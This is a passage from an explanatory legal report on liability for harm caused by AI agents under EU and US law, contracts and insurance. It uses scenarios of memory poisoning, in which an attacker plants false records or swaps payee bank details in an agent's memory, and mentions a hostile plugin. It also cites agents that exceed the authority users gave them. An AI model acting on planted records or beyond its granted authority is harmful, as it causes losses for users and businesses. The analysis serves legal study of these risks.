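| Injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| The homeowner's ruined floors and furniture | Yes |
| A laptop used for both work and private purposes | Yes |
| Deleted family photos | Yes, but not if a free backup exists |
| Files used even partly for work | No |
| Damage to the defective agent itself | No |
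| Money that an agent pays to the wrong person | Not by itself |
| Leaked memories | No, though the GDPR may provide compensation |

EU law treats work property and work data differently, which matters for anyone who is self-employed. If a defective agent destroys a freelancer's laptop, the freelancer can claim for the laptop but not for the client files on it. Wagner defends the exclusion of work data because a single attack could otherwise expose software companies to very large claims that are hard to predict. Even for private data, he expects most claims to be small. The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), covers the cost of restoring deleted data but not its sentimental value.

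The exclusion of purely financial loss affects agents more than most products because much of what agents do is buy, pay and book. Banks are not offering to cover these losses either. According to ActuIA, JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any losses themselves.

A consumer might get around the exclusion if an attacker overwrote a true memory. For example, an attacker might replace a plumber's bank details in the household agent's memory, so that the agent pays the attacker €2,000. The directive covers the corruption of private data and all material losses that result from it, so the consumer could argue that the €2,000 is such a loss. The manufacturer would answer that the only loss from the corruption is the cost of restoring the old details. The consumer's argument is weaker if the attacker only added a new record, because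 the existing data would be intact.

### Is a false memory information or a defect?

The homeowner's hardest legal problem may be the false record itself. If it is only wrong information, the directive may not apply.

The main precedent is a 2021 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that wrong advice does not make a newspaper a defective product. The Austrian paper *Krone* had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader was hurt. Wagner expects the same result under the new directive if a chatbot gives grossly wrong medical advice, even if someone falls ill. He approves because courts have to weigh freedom of information against other rights in such cases, and the test for a defective product does not allow this.

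On this view, a memory record is the content of a file. A skill that consists only of written instructions is much like an e-book, and its author is not a manufacturer, just as a cookbook's author is not.

There are good arguments on the other side. Wagner acknowledges that the court relied mainly on the old directive's exclusion of services, whereas the new one covers some. The European Parliament and Council list the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as a related service, although traffic data is information. They also count files that control 3D printers as products. In both examples a machine uses the information directly, as the household agent did. Nobody had a chance to doubt the record before the heating went off, whereas the reader in *Krone* could have doubted the advice. Freedom of information also matters less when no person reads the text.

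Because the traffic example doesn't prove that every wrong record is a defect, the homeowner should focus on how the software handled the record. A service has failed as software if it stores a stranger's email as fact or returns another household's memory. An agent has also failed if it turns off the heating in January without checking for signs that someone is home. If the homeowner typed the false statement and the service stored it accurately, the homeowner can complain only about the agent.

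Courts may eventually distinguish between agents that act on false information and agents that merely repeat it, but any such rule will leave some difficult cases. For example, a memory service might lose the record of a user's penicillin allergy, and the agent might then tell the user that amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, is safe. The user has received wrong advice, as in Wagner's chatbot example, but the advice was wrong because software lost data.

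Liability for a harmful skill may depend on who added it. The definition of a component includes intangible items and doesn't require the component to be a product itself. If the developer ships a skill with the agent, dangerous instructions could therefore make the whole agent defective, even if the text alone is only information. If the user added the skill independently, its author is liable only if the skill itself is a product. A bundled script would count as software, but plain instructions might not. A manufacturer could object even when it shipped the skill with the agent, because the recitals exclude the content of digital files from product liability. No court can have settled this yet, because the rules cover only products sold from 9 December 2026.

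### Getting the evidence

The homeowner has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but most of the evidence is in the companies' logs. Once the owner has sued and presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order may require the defendant to compile a new document, such as a readable history of the false record. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. The defendant can also request evidence from the owner, such as the owner's messages to the agent.

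Wagner notes that the directive gives no right to evidence from anyone who is not a party to the case, or to evidence before a lawsuit begins. A homeowner who sues only the agent developer may therefore get the prompt but not the memory provider's record of how it wrote the memory, a problem the homeowner can avoid by suing both companies.

The German government estimates that disclosure will take a company 40 minutes per case and cost German businesses a total of about €26,000 a year. Forty minutes may be realistic for handing over a test certificate, but tracing one memory through two companies' logs could take days.

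The court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule that was meant to prevent this kind of damage. A product without legally required logging is one example.
- The damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. Switching off the heating in an occupied house in midwinter might qualify.

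If the defect is established and the damage is typical of it, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. If the case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant has to show only that a defect is likely, or that it likely caused the damage. People who sue over an AI system don't have to explain how it works or why that makes their case hard to prove. These rules should help victims of memory poisoning, who may be unable to make the agent repeat its mistake.

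The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions, so good records protect companies as well as claimants. A memory provider that can show exactly what it received and returned is in a much better position than one that kept no records. Wagner points out that the directive contradicts itself, because one article treats breaking a safety rule as a defect, while another treats it only as grounds for presuming one. Until the Court of Justice resolves this, a developer that shipped an agent without a required safeguard can't be sure it will get a chance to prove the agent was safe.

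The homeowner has three years to sue after learning, or having reason to learn, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market. A claim over a memory that causes harm weeks after an attacker planted it is well within both limits.

### Defences

A manufacturer is normally not liable if the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. This defence will rarely work for agents, because it does not apply if the defect lies in software, an update or a related service within the manufacturer's control, or in the lack of an update needed for safety.

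A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. Wagner knows of no German case in 40 years in which this defence succeeded. A memory provider would struggle to use it after an ordinary poisoning attack, since researchers have published many such attacks.

The memory provider's best defence is that the agent's design was at fault. A component manufacturer isn't liable if the defect in the finished product comes from that product's design or its manufacturer's instructions. If the memory service had labelled the record about the drained pipes as an unverified claim from an outside email, and the developer's software had ignored the label, the provider could blame the agent's design.

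The same defence would help Mem0 if a developer left out the user identifier that Mem0 tells developers to include in every search. It would not help with the bug that made Mem0's software ignore filters, because that bug could occur even if the developer had designed the agent correctly. In either case the agent developer remains liable to the homeowner, since the defence protects only the component's manufacturer.

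Companies can't reduce what they owe by blaming the attacker. If an agent was defective because it was too easy to poison, its manufacturer is liable for the whole loss even though a criminal exploited the weakness. A court may reduce the compensation if the injured person was also at fault, for example by carelessly failing to install an update that would have prevented the damage.

Warnings and contract terms offer little protection against liability. Warning users to treat third-party skills as untrusted does not make an unsafe agent safe, and under the directive no contract can limit or exclude liability to the injured person.

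### Joint liability and small suppliers

If the developer and the memory provider are both liable, they are jointly and severally liable, as companies can be under the GDPR. Whichever pays the homeowner can seek to recover money from the other under national law. Under the German government's bill, each company's share depends mainly on how far it caused the damage.

Under the directive, an agent developer loses its right of recourse against the manufacturer of a defective software component if it waived that right by contract and the manufacturer was a small enterprise when it put the component on the market. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million, including its partner and linked companies, so a small subsidiary of a large group would not qualify. Many memory start-ups would qualify, and would keep the protection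 for that component even if they grew later.

The waiver doesn't affect the homeowner, who can still claim full compensation from the start-up. But if the agent developer pays first, it can't recover the money from the start-up. A developer that accepts such a term should therefore treat the start-up's mistakes as its own when it buys insurance.

Wagner expects suppliers to put these waivers in their standard terms, which German courts can strike down as unfair. He advised the legislature to state that standard terms may include the waivers. The government's bill contained no rule on waivers, on the grounds that companies are already free to agree on them. By that reasoning, a larger memory provider could bargain for a waiver too.

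### Who bears the loss from open-source parts

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Publishing code in an open repository doesn't count as commercial activity by itself, but charging for the software does, and so does collecting personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

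A company that gives software away to attract paying customers can't rely on this exemption. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026), writing as a small Austrian software developer, doubts that a free tool on a company's website would be exempt, but is not certain. The same doubt applies to a memory provider that publishes a free package alongside its paid service.

If an agent developer builds a volunteer's memory library into a commercial agent, the developer, not the volunteer, is liable for the library's defects. The developer has no recourse against the volunteer under the directive. This is reasonable because the developer chose the library and earns money from the agent, and because volunteers might stop publishing if one mistake could bankrupt them.

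The homeowner is worse off if they find the same volunteer's plugin and connect it themselves. Neither the volunteer nor the agent developer is then liable for the plugin's defect under the directive, so the homeowner bears the loss unless the agent was also defective or national law offers another claim. Someone who deliberately adds hostile code, as the developer of postmark-mcp did, can still be liable under national law for intentional harm, but the victim would have to find that person, who might not be able to pay.

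### Whether national laws are ready

A directive takes effect through national laws, which not every country has passed. According to Januschewsky, the German parliament adopted its act on 8 October 2026 and published it on 27 October. Austria had only a ministry's draft. Consultation on the draft ended on 12 November, and by 4 December the government had not sent a bill to parliament.

The delay matters because a consumer can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. If Austria misses the deadline, an Austrian homeowner will have to rely on the 1988 product liability act, under which it was disputed whether software is a product. Courts must interpret that act in line with the directive as far as the act's wording allows. The homeowner could also sue the Austrian state for late implementation, but that would take longer.

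### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for AI claims that product liability leaves out. The directive would have applied to claims under national law in which the victim must prove fault. It would have given victims access to evidence about high-risk systems and let courts presume in some cases that a company's fault caused what its AI did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

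heise online's *Schäden durch KI* (2026) reported in September that the EU was discussing liability again. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the centrist parties supporting Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over the issue in the European Parliament on 22 October. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, argued that AI companies should have to pay for damage, just as the manufacturer of an exploding phone charger does. She wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI.

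Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook and that Europe needs less regulation. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, also considers the AI Act sufficient for the risks from agents. But Jahangir's guest Risto Uuk, of the Future of Life Institute, lists Axel Voss, a German from Kokalari's own group, among the members who see gaps in the law.

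Wagner also thinks the Commission was right to drop the proposal. But he wants a right to evidence in all civil cases, because he sees little sense in giving that right to people hurt by defective products but not to people hurt in road accidents.

Van Sparrentak's comparison is partly out of date, because the manufacturer of a defective agent that starts a fire will be liable much like the manufacturer of a charger. Her argument is stronger for harm during testing, before a product is on the market. Kokalari's answer doesn't address compensation, since the AI Act imposes duties and fines but gives victims no claim for damages. But reviving the 2022 proposal would do little for the shop. Its refund agent is probably not high-risk, so the right to evidence would not apply, and the shop would still need a national law that lets it claim a purely financial loss.

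## Who pays for harm under United States law

The shop would also struggle to recover its refund in the United States. No federal law sets out who pays when an AI agent causes harm, so most claims depend on state law, and judges in different states can reach different answers. Someone who wants compensation from a memory provider or plugin author has four main routes.

| Route | What the claimant must prove | Where it tends to fail |
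|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The supplier owed the claimant a duty of care, broke it and so caused harm | The loss is only money, or nobody can show which part caused it |
| Product liability | A defective product caused injury or damaged other property | The part is a service or mere information, or the loss is only money |
| Misrepresentation | The claimant relied on the supplier's false statement and lost money | The claimant never read the statement, or it was vague praise |
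| Data breach claim | Poor security exposed the claimant's data and caused real harm | The claimant can't show that anyone misused the data |

Plaintiffs can get evidence more easily in the United States than under the EU directive. A homeowner who sues only the agent developer can subpoena the memory provider's logs, because American courts let the parties demand evidence from outsiders. If the homeowner learns from the logs that the service stored a stranger's email as fact, she can cite the published research on memory poisoning and argue that a careful provider would have screened for it.

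### When the only loss is money

Under the economic-loss rule, someone who has lost only money usually can't recover it through a negligence or product liability claim and has to rely on a contract instead. One reason is that businesses can agree in advance who bears such losses. Another is that one careless act can cost many people money. For example, a crash that closes a bridge delays thousands of drivers, and courts don't want to make the careless driver pay for all their losses.

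The rule doesn't block a claim by the homeowner with burst pipes, because the water ruined floors and furniture. It probably does block a claim by the shop whose agent paid a stranger. The shop has a contract with the agent developer but usually none with the memory provider, so it would have to claim from the developer, which would then claim from the provider under a separate contract. If either contract caps liability, the party claiming under it could be left with the loss.

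States apply the economic-loss rule differently. Florida's Supreme Court limited it to product liability in 2013, so a negligence claim for financial losses may have a better chance there. Many states also make exceptions for fraud. In May 2025, a Georgia judge let Delta Air Lines pursue a gross negligence claim against the security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty software update had grounded thousands of Delta flights. Delta put its losses at about $500 million. The ruling did not decide whether CrowdStrike was liable, but it suggests that the rule may not protect a memory provider that releases an untested update.

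### Software as a product

American courts disagree about whether software is a product. The ruling most relevant to AI suppliers is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia had sued Google and Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI chatbots, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide.

The court treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the chatbot's messages. It drew on an earlier Florida case in which a man hit by a Lyft driver blamed the company's app for distracting the driver. The judge in that case also treated the app as a product, because the claim concerned the app itself rather than anything it expressed.

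As in the EU, the homeowner would therefore do better to blame how the software handled a record than to blame the record's content. The American position on free plugins is more uncertain. Strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, generally covers only those in the business of supplying products, so a volunteer author would normally face a negligence claim, if any.

The court also found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, because the defendants had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. A memory provider can control what its service stores, but may have no control over what the agent does with it. The provider would therefore have a reasonable argument against liability if the developer let the agent switch off heating based on one record.

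*Garcia* is weak authority, though. A single trial judge issued the ruling at an early stage, when the court had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. In January 2026, the companies agreed "in principle" to settle this and similar cases (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). No jury heard the case, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

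### When the supplier of a component is liable

Google had not released the Character.AI app, so Garcia argued that it had supplied a component. The court applied section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law that many American judges follow. Under section 5, a component supplier is liable for harm from the finished product in either of two situations:

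- The component was itself defective, and the defect caused the harm.
- The supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

A supplier of a sound, general-purpose part is therefore not liable merely because somebody built a dangerous product with it. Applied to the household agent, the doctrine might work like this, assuming that the court accepts a memory service as a product:

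| What happened | Is the memory provider liable? |
|---|---|
| The service ignored the search filter and returned another household's record | Probably, because the component was defective |
| The service labelled a claim as coming from an outside email, and the developer's software ignored the label | Probably not, because the component worked |
| The same, but the provider's engineers had helped design how this agent acts on memories | Possibly, because the provider took part in a dangerous integration |
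| The developer read about the provider's design and wrote its own version | Probably not, because the provider supplied no component |

The last row follows a distinction in *Garcia*. Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had only used technology similar to a model Google had described publicly. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development, and had provided computing services the app could not exist without. The court found this enough for the claim to continue. A Google spokesperson disagreed, telling Law360 that the company had not created, designed or managed any component of the app (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

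It is unclear how much participation counts as "substantial". The court contrasted Google's alleged role with that of a car-seat maker that had designed its seats together with the car manufacturer. An earlier court had found that this joint design work was not enough, since most components are designed to fit a finished product. A memory provider that publishes a standard interface and answers support questions looks more like the seat maker. If being indispensable were enough, almost every hosted memory provider would be at risk of liability. The better reading of *Garcia* is that Google's alleged contribution to the underlying technology also mattered.

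The court also let Garcia pursue Google for aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial assistance. Generic business services don't count as substantial assistance, but the court noted that Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs. A memory provider that customises its service for an agent it knows to be dangerous could face the same claim.

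### Parts that an agent picks while running

Courts developed the component doctrine for parts that a manufacturer chooses in advance. In a June 2026 post on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, Srinivasan objected that the components of an AI agent system aren't always chosen that way. One company's agent may pass a task to another company's agent, which calls a third, without any person choosing that combination. A court would then have to decide whether the first agent's developer had assembled a product from parts it never specified.

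This objection doesn't affect most memory services, because the developer picks one before launch. It does apply to plugins that an agent finds for itself, but the doctrine still covers some of these cases. If a plugin sends the wrong temperature to a thermostat, it is defective no matter who or what selected it. The homeowner can also argue that the agent's own design was defective because the developer let it use plugins that nobody had reviewed, without proving that the developer assembled anything.

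The objection is strongest when every part works as its author intended. Suppose the owner wants the heating off from 12 March. The agent finds a calendar plugin that writes this date as 12/03 and a thermostat plugin that reads 12/03 as 3 December, so the heating goes off in December and the pipes freeze. Neither plugin is defective by itself, and neither author helped design the agent. The owner's best claim is against the agent developer, on the grounds that a safe agent would have checked the date before acting on it.

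To make that claim, the owner has to discover that the two plugins disagreed. Srinivasan considers the lack of records showing this the main problem, and wants lawmakers to require a log of every handoff. The component doctrine can cover many agents that choose their own parts, but only if someone can find out which parts they chose.

### When a vendor acts for its customer

A supplier may also be liable because it acts on its customer's behalf. Lawyers call such a supplier the customer's agent, in a sense unrelated to AI.

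Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software, and was rejected every time. In 2023, he sued Workday but none of the employers. The federal ban on job discrimination covers "any agent" of an employer (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let Mobley continue on this basis, because Workday's software allegedly took part in hiring decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, but not his claims that the software had a discriminatory effect.

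The case is still undecided. In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked her to break up that group and to refuse class actions over race, sex, age and disability, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and points out that each customer switches on and configures the features. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026).

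Chang would draw the line according to how much weight a vendor's output carries in the decision. Workday, which scores candidates, would fall on one side, and a company that only supplies a database would fall on the other. A memory service could fall on either side. If it stores interview notes and returns them unchanged, it resembles the database. If its extraction model turns "asked about part-time work" into "may lack commitment", it is closer to Workday, because its output now includes an assessment of the candidate.

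Even then, a memory provider could argue that it never agreed to act for the employer. Chang relies on the contract between Workday and each employer to show that the employer chose to have Workday act for it. An employer that buys a hiring agent may not know which memory service the agent uses, so the theory fits the agent developer better than the memory provider. The theory also would not help the shop recover its refund, because it depends on the wording of discrimination law.

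Chang also argues that the theory can still hold even though the federal government withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025, because the theory rests on the ordinary legal meaning of "agent". This is one scholar's argument, and no appeals court has ruled on it in this case.

In June 2026, a judge let claims under California law stand against Workday because its headquarters are in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. People who live outside California could make similar arguments against other AI suppliers based there.

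### False statements about security

A misrepresentation claim is often the best option for a business that has lost only money, because the economic-loss rule is less likely to block it. The business must have relied on a false statement of fact. An agent developer that chose a memory service because of invented poisoning-test results could have a good claim, but the shop, which never saw those results, probably would not.

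Specific claims about security are legally riskier than general praise, as the case against SolarWinds shows. In 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, sued the company and its security chief, accusing them of misleading investors through statements made before and after the 2020 attack. A judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024. He considered the company's general praise of its own security in blog posts and podcasts too vague to mislead anyone. But he let the SEC pursue its claim over a statement on the company's website that described its passwords and access controls in specific terms.

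On 20 November 2025, the SEC permanently dropped the rest of the case, so no court decided whether that statement was fraudulent. The SEC said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. The 2024 ruling also concerned investors, so a customer would have to bring a different claim. Still, a signed attestation that a named build system produced a plugin is a specific statement, whereas "enterprise-grade security" probably is not. Buyers who want something they can enforce should therefore insist on specific statements, which cautious suppliers have a reason to avoid.

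False assurances to the federal government are riskier, because the government can claim three times its losses under the False Claims Act. In July 2025, Illumina, which makes DNA-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million over allegations that it had sold federal agencies systems with security flaws while claiming that the systems met security standards. The settlement did not establish that the allegations were true.

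### Who pays after a data breach

When a supplier's software leaks data, people often sue the company they gave the data to. In May 2023, criminals used a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer tool made by Progress Software, to steal data from thousands of organisations. A federal judge narrowed the resulting lawsuits in 2025 but let negligence claims continue against both Progress and companies that had used the tool, according to *MOVEit Data Breach MDL Advances With Slimmed Frame* (Grande, 2025).

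Law360's *IN RE*, a running list of news about the litigation, includes three settlements, none of them with Progress:

- **December 2025:** Cadence Bank agreed to pay $5.25 million.
- **March 2026:** A family-owned bank in Nebraska agreed to pay $2.4 million.
- **April 2026:** Bank of America and the accounting firm EY agreed to pay $2.5 million to nearly 200,000 people, or about $12.50 each before any deductions.

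These deals show that a deployer can end up paying for a breach that began with a flaw in someone else's software, though they don't establish that the companies were careless. Workers affected by the LiteLLM attack have likewise mostly sued Mercor, which held their data.

In 2021, the US Supreme Court ruled that a mere risk of future harm is not enough to claim damages in federal court, a limit the GDPR does not impose. Someone whose memory records leaked may therefore have to show that a criminal used them, or that the leak has already harmed them in some other way. In California, however, consumers can claim roughly $100 to $800 each without proving a loss if a business's poor security let someone steal certain unencrypted data. That data includes medical information but would not include an ordinary memory record about a damaged package.

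### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The law firm Baker Botts describes it as narrow. It creates no new right to compensation, so the shop would still have to overcome the economic-loss rule.

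Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another company was at fault. Late amendments clarified the law's effect on such defences and evidence, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. If the household agent switches off the heating, its developer can't use the defence that the agent acted autonomously, and the memory provider can't use that defence for its extraction model. But the developer can try to prove that the memory service returned another household's record, and the memory provider can argue that the developer should have checked the record.

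As worded, AB 316 denies the defence to every company that developed, modified or used the AI, although Srinivasan complains that it does not specify which of several companies loses the defence. The law does not set out how those companies should divide the damages, which depends on other state rules.

Suppose repairs cost the homeowner $100,000, a jury finds the memory provider 60% at fault and the developer 40%, and the provider is bankrupt. In California, the homeowner could normally collect the full $100,000 from the developer, because companies at fault are jointly liable for costs such as repairs. In Florida, the developer would normally owe only $40,000, and the homeowner would bear the remaining $60,000.

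Connecticut has adopted a narrower ban. According to Mills, employers there have been unable to use AI as a defence against discrimination claims since 1 October 2026.

### Whether federal law could override the states

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let injured people sue developers for defective designs or missing warnings. The bill would remove much of the doubt that *Garcia* left about AI software.

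In December 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told his advisers to draft a federal law overriding those that conflict with his policy. The order can't cancel AB 316 by itself; that would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. The Senate had rejected an earlier attempt that July, voting 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

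An override might not affect most of the claims a homeowner could bring. Negligence and product liability law apply to all kinds of businesses, and the version of the moratorium the House passed exempted such general laws. AB 316 is more vulnerable because it applies only to AI. Without it, a developer could again argue that its agent acted autonomously, though a court would not have to accept that argument.

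## What contracts and insurance shift between companies

Whichever country's law applies, companies can agree in advance how to split many losses between themselves. If a false memory leads a shop's agent to refund a stranger, the shop's contract with the agent developer largely determines how much the shop can recover. The developer's contract with the memory provider then determines how much of that amount the developer can pass on.

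| Clause | What it settles | What a developer could ask of a memory provider |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | What the supplier promises about the product | Searches always apply the customer's filters |
| Liability cap | The most the supplier will pay, however large the loss | A higher cap if the service mixes up customers' records |
| Indemnity | Who covers claims by outsiders | The provider pays if people sue over a leak it caused |
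| Security duties | What protection the supplier maintains, and when it reports an incident | Notice within 24 hours, with a list of affected records |
| Notice of change | Which changes the supplier announces | 30 days' warning of a new extraction model |
| Audit rights | What the customer may inspect | The history of a disputed record and the search logs |
| Duties passed on | Whether the supplier's own suppliers accept the same terms | The same warning from the company that makes the extraction model |

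EU law requires a written agreement on information and help for high-risk agents, but leaves the companies to decide who pays.

### What memory providers promise

In nearly identical wording, Mem0's *Platform Access and Usage Agreement* and the *Terms of Service* (2026) of Zep, another memory provider, make the customer, here the agent developer, solely responsible for the accuracy of its content. That content includes "Outputs", which are whatever the service's AI tools generate from the customer's messages. A memory record written by an extraction model appears to fit this definition, so the developer is responsible under the contract if the model records a stranger's question as a fact. The developer has a better argument if the service returns another customer's record, because the complaint is then about the search software, not the accuracy of an output.

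| Subject | Mem0 | Zep |
|---|---|---|
| Outside AI models used by the service | Accepts no liability | Accepts no liability |
| Promise of reasonable security and prompt notice of incidents | Only for customers with a signed order form | Only for paid plans |
| Activity under the customer's API keys | Customer solely responsible | Customer solely responsible |
| Training AI on customer content | Free plan only, apart from aggregated, de-identified data | Permitted, with no exception for paid plans |
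| Testing for vulnerabilities | Needs written consent | Needs written consent |
| Benchmarking | Prohibited | Allowed for internal evaluation; publication needs consent |

A developer who pays for Mem0 by credit card, without an order form, therefore gets no contractual promise of security measures. The developer also needs permission before running poisoning tests against either service. Nightly tests with invented conversations might count as benchmarking under Mem0's terms, so the developer should get consent for those too.

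Zep promises to process personal data only on the customer's instructions, but its agreement defines those instructions to include Zep's exercise of its own rights, which include training. A separate data processing agreement would override Zep's agreement where the two conflict, so developers with European customers should insist on one.

Zep gives 30 days' notice if a change materially reduces the core functions described in an order form. A paying customer harmed by the change can leave and get a refund for the unused period. A new extraction model that drops conditions from refund requests might not count as such a change, since the service would still store and return memories. E2B, which runs infrastructure for agents, promises in its *Terms of Service* to make reasonable efforts to keep updates compatible with customers' existing software for 12 months. But a memory service can remain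 compatible, with exactly the same interface, and still start storing different facts.

Contracts further along the supply chain also leave the choice of components to the customer. Zapier, which connects AI agents to other companies' applications, says in a guide that the customer chooses which applications to connect. Its standard agreement makes the customer responsible for all uses under its account. But its enterprise agreement (Zapier, 2025) lists each side's indemnities among its "Excluded Claims", which normally means the liability cap doesn't apply to them. AWS Marketplace, which sells Mem0 subscriptions, does not warrant that vendors' product descriptions are accurate, so a developer misled by a listing would have to pursue the vendor.

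Contracts can also leave a gap when a supplier relies on its own suppliers. Zep names Amazon, Microsoft, Ubicloud and OpenAI as its sub-suppliers. OpenAI's language models transform the data customers submit, but the developer has no contract with OpenAI for that work, and Zep disclaims liability for outside models. The GDPR partly closes this gap for personal data, because a processor stays fully liable to its customer when a sub-processor breaks its data protection duties.

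### How a cap works in practice

Supermemory's *Terms of Service* cap the company's total liability at what the customer paid in the 12 months before the claim. TermScout, which rates contracts, describes 12 months of fees as the usual cap for online software in *Evaluating AI Contract Terms When Standards Don't Exist*. The law firm Honigman writes in *AI insurance gap* that most AI vendor agreements also apply this cap to indemnities.

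Suppose the developer pays a memory provider €200 a month, and the shop pays the developer €1,000 a month. Both contracts have run for a year and cap liability at 12 months' fees. A fault in the memory service then leads the agent to pay €90,000 to the wrong people over a holiday weekend.

| Company | Most it has to pay the next company | What it finally loses |
|---|---|---|
| Memory provider | €2,400 to the developer | €2,400 |
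| Agent developer | €12,000 to the shop | €9,600 |
| Shop | Not applicable | €78,000 |

The provider caused the whole loss but bears less than 3% of it. If the developer had subscribed only two months before the loss, the provider's cap would be €400.

Courts in many places refuse to apply a contract's liability cap to deliberate wrongdoing, and some also refuse for gross negligence. This helps explain why Delta accused CrowdStrike of gross negligence over a faulty update. CrowdStrike maintained that their contract limited its liability to less than $10 million, a small fraction of Delta's claimed losses.

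### Where the 88% and 17% figures come from

Articles on AI contracts often repeat that 88% of AI vendors cap their own liability and only 17% promise compliance. Both numbers come from TermScout data that Mack published through a Stanford law centre in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*.

| Term in the contract | AI vendors | Online software generally |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
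| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Commits to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Claims data rights beyond what the service needs | 92% | 63% |

The two 17% figures are separate and easy to confuse. AI vendors cap their liability 88% of the time, only slightly more often than ordinary software vendors do. The gap is much wider for promises that the product works as documented, which AI vendors make less often. A vendor must obey the law even if its contract doesn't include a promise to do so.

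Mack compared "a sampling of contracts" but doesn't say how many, how she chose them, or whether they were published forms or negotiated deals. That last distinction could change the results a good deal. An earlier analysis of TermScout data, Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability* (2022), separated 880 vendor forms from 289 negotiated agreements and treated only the negotiated ones as evidence of what the market accepts. The figures are also ageing. Mack (2025), in *Strategies for Negotiating AI Vendor Contracts*, was already using TermScout's data in March 2025, before most companies bought agents. The figures are decent evidence that vendors' terms favour vendors, but they don't show what a memory provider will concede to a buyer.

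### What JPMorgan's terms say about agents

In October 2026, news outlets reported that JPMorgan Chase leaves customers to bear losses caused by AI agents. The reports concern outside agents that customers let into their accounts, not an agent the bank supplies. The terms were already in JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026), which dates from 18 March.

Under that agreement, the bank treats an agent's instructions as the customer's own and has no duty to investigate whether the agent had authority. The customer is responsible even if the agent misreads an instruction or "exceeds the authority you gave it". A customer who withdraws permission must keep proof and produce it on request. So if someone poisons a household agent's memory to make it pay the wrong plumber, the bank will treat the payment as authorised. The customer would have to claim from the agent developer, whose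 terms may limit its liability to a fixed amount.

On 13 October, JPMorgan chief executive Jamie Dimon told investors that the bank was blocking outside agents. A spokesperson quoted by Hong (2026) in *'You don't want rogue agents'* said the bank refuses agents that log in with customers' credentials but supports data sharing through approved services. Hong contrasts this with Scalable Capital, a German bank that lets AI assistants place trades once the user approves them, but not make payments or withdraw money. This limit prevents some of the losses, while JPMorgan's terms only determine who bears them.

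Other banks have taken a similar position on liability. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026) reported the changes in late November.

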